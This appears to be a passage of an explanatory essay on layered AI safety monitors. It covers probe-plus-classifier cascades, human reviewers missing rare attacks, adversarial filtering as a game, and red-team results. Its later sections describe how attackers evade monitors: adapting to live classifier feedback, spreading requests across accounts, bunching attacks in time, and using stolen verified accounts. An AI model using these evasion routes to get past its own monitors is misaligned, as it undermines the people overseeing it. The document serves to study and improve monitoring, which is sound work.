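A bird that is unsure of an insect can taste it before swallowing, and a monitor can likewise check doubtful cases again. In Anthropic's newer system, a probe checks every exchange and passes 5.5 per cent of them to a small language model, which reads the request and the answer together. The system combines the scores from both and refuses about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed on. The probe can use a low cut-off because its flags lead to another check rather than a refusal.

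In the worked example, suppose the monitor becomes the first stage and passes on the most suspicious 5.5 per cent of harmless requests. It also passes on 92 per cent of attacks, which leaves about 600 harmless requests per attack instead of 10,000. Suppose the second stage also has a *d* of 3, but its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the best cut-off for the requests the second stage receives, the two stages together catch 88 per cent of attacks and flag 0.5 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 77 per cent and 1.2 per cent for the single monitor.

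The benefit of a second check depends heavily on its mistakes being unrelated to those of the first. A bird gets new evidence by tasting its prey, because its tongue detects the poison that the colours only advertise. A second classifier processes the same conversation as the first, so their mistakes may overlap. In tests on attempted attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than scores from two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

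Kramár and colleagues instead used a probe to classify the clear cases, both positive and negative, and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model. This combination made slightly fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap widely, so the evidence is much stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

In the worked example, 8 per cent of attacks never reach the second stage, so improving that stage cannot catch them. OpenAI's choice of a topic classifier for the first stage therefore makes sense. Subject matter is a crude cue, but the first stage needs to pass on everything relevant, and a false alarm there uses only some extra computing.

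### People who look for rare things

The last check is sometimes a person; OpenAI, for example, sends some accounts with repeated flags to human reviewers. If reviewers received every alarm from the single monitor in the example, about one case in 150 would be a real attack, and people are bad at finding things that rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did.

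The threshold rule suggests a reason, since somebody who wants to be right as often as possible should demand more evidence for something rare. Wolfe and colleagues tested this explanation in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) and found that the volunteers had moved their threshold without losing their ability to tell a tool from clutter. That shift makes sense if misses and false alarms matter equally, but not if a miss could let a weapon onto an aircraft.

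Others suspected that after hundreds of empty pictures, people press "no" before they have finished looking. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), let people take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) tried this with harder pictures, people still missed many rare targets.

Professionals miss rare targets too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers, compared with 12 per cent when radiologists read the same cases in a set where half had cancer.

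The remedy that worked in the 2007 experiments was short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback, which helped volunteers keep a better threshold when targets became rare again. Developers could do the same for reviewers by mixing known attacks into the queue. A fixed classifier does not need this, because a long run of harmless requests does not change its threshold.

### Attackers who respond to the filter

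The discussion so far has assumed that attacks don't change in response to the monitor. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) drops that assumption and treats spam filtering as a game. Each change to a message has a cost, so the spammer makes the cheapest set of changes that gets the message past the filter, or gives up if those changes would cost more than the message would earn.

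Spam altered in this way will tend to look just innocent enough to pass, and the filter can use that. Dalvi and colleagues' improved filter checks whether a spammer could have produced an apparently innocent message from obvious spam with little effort, and if so is more likely to flag it. In their experiments it did far better than an ordinary filter. They assumed, however, that each side knew the other's methods and what the other stood to gain or lose, which real opponents have to guess. The spammer was also responding to the ordinary filter rather than the improved one, so both sides could adapt further.

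Casey, Massey and Mishra simulate such a contest over many generations in *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*. The predators avoid any prey whose signal is close enough to a reference point. Predators and prey both reproduce according to their success, with occasional mutations. If all the prey are toxic, both sides gain from a clear warning, and they soon settle on one. If all the prey are edible, no warning lasts, because the prey keep evolving towards the signals that predators avoid, and the predators keep changing which signals they avoid. When edible mimics join toxic prey that share a warning, they can make the warning unstable or destroy it.

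Casey, Kellner and others had applied the same kind of game to computer security in *Deception, Identity, and Security* (2019), which concerns attackers who pose as many network users at once. A monitor faces both simulated situations together. Honest users, like toxic prey, benefit from being recognised, while attackers gain by copying any sign of honesty that is easy to copy.

Developers can ask for a sign that is harder to fake, such as a verified identity. OpenAI verifies organisations that defend computer systems. In tests that involved proving a software flaw was exploitable, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks with the ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent with the settings for approved defenders. The threshold rule supports treating verified users differently. If verification reduces attacks from one in 10,000 requests to one in 100,000, the best cut-off in the worked example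 flags a tenth as many harmless requests. But it also misses half the remaining attacks, so a stolen account in the trusted group is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the risks.

### Why average prevalence misleads

An attacker loses little by failing and can try again, whereas a hoverfly may die if its disguise fails and cannot choose to meet birds only when they are careless. If each attempt has an independent 77 per cent chance of being caught, as in the worked example, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 93 per cent. Even if the monitor caught 93 per cent of attempts, at least one of the ten would get through about half the time.

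The same persistence can expose the attacker if the developer tracks flags by account. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker who sends only attacks. After one flagged request, the chance that the sender is the attacker is below 1 per cent. It rises to about 30 per cent after two flags in two requests, and to over 95 per cent after three in three. These figures again assume that the monitor's mistakes are unrelated. In practice, an honest security researcher who triggers one false alarm will probably trigger more, so repeated flags are weaker evidence than these figures suggest. An attacker can also keep evidence from building up by spreading requests across many accounts.

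Timing causes a similar problem. Suppose attacks average one per 10,000 harmless requests over a month, but all come on a single day. On that day there is one attack for every 333 harmless requests. Someone who knew the day in advance could set a cut-off that caught 97 per cent of the attacks and flagged 13 per cent of that day's harmless requests, then flag nothing for the rest of the month. This would flag 0.4 per cent of the month's harmless requests. A cut-off based on the average rate would do worse on both counts, catching 77 per cent of attacks and flagging 1.2 per cent of harmless requests. Birds can adjust to wasps that appear every summer, but attackers have every reason to avoid a regular pattern, which makes the day hard to predict.

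Tests with recorded attacks don't measure how well a monitor works against attackers who adapt to it. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against a chatbot, their probe cut the success rate from 8.3 to 0.6 per cent. The attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt.

Testers who adapt their attacks do better. The UK government's AI Security Institute found general ways to get past GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing that OpenAI reports, often within hours. The testers had more information than a real attacker would, including live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to close each gap they reported, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

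Against such opponents, the effort needed for a successful attack is more informative than the average share of attacks caught. Cunningham and colleagues report both the number of serious weaknesses and the time needed to find them. Testers found only one in the final system, and finding it took 30 hours.
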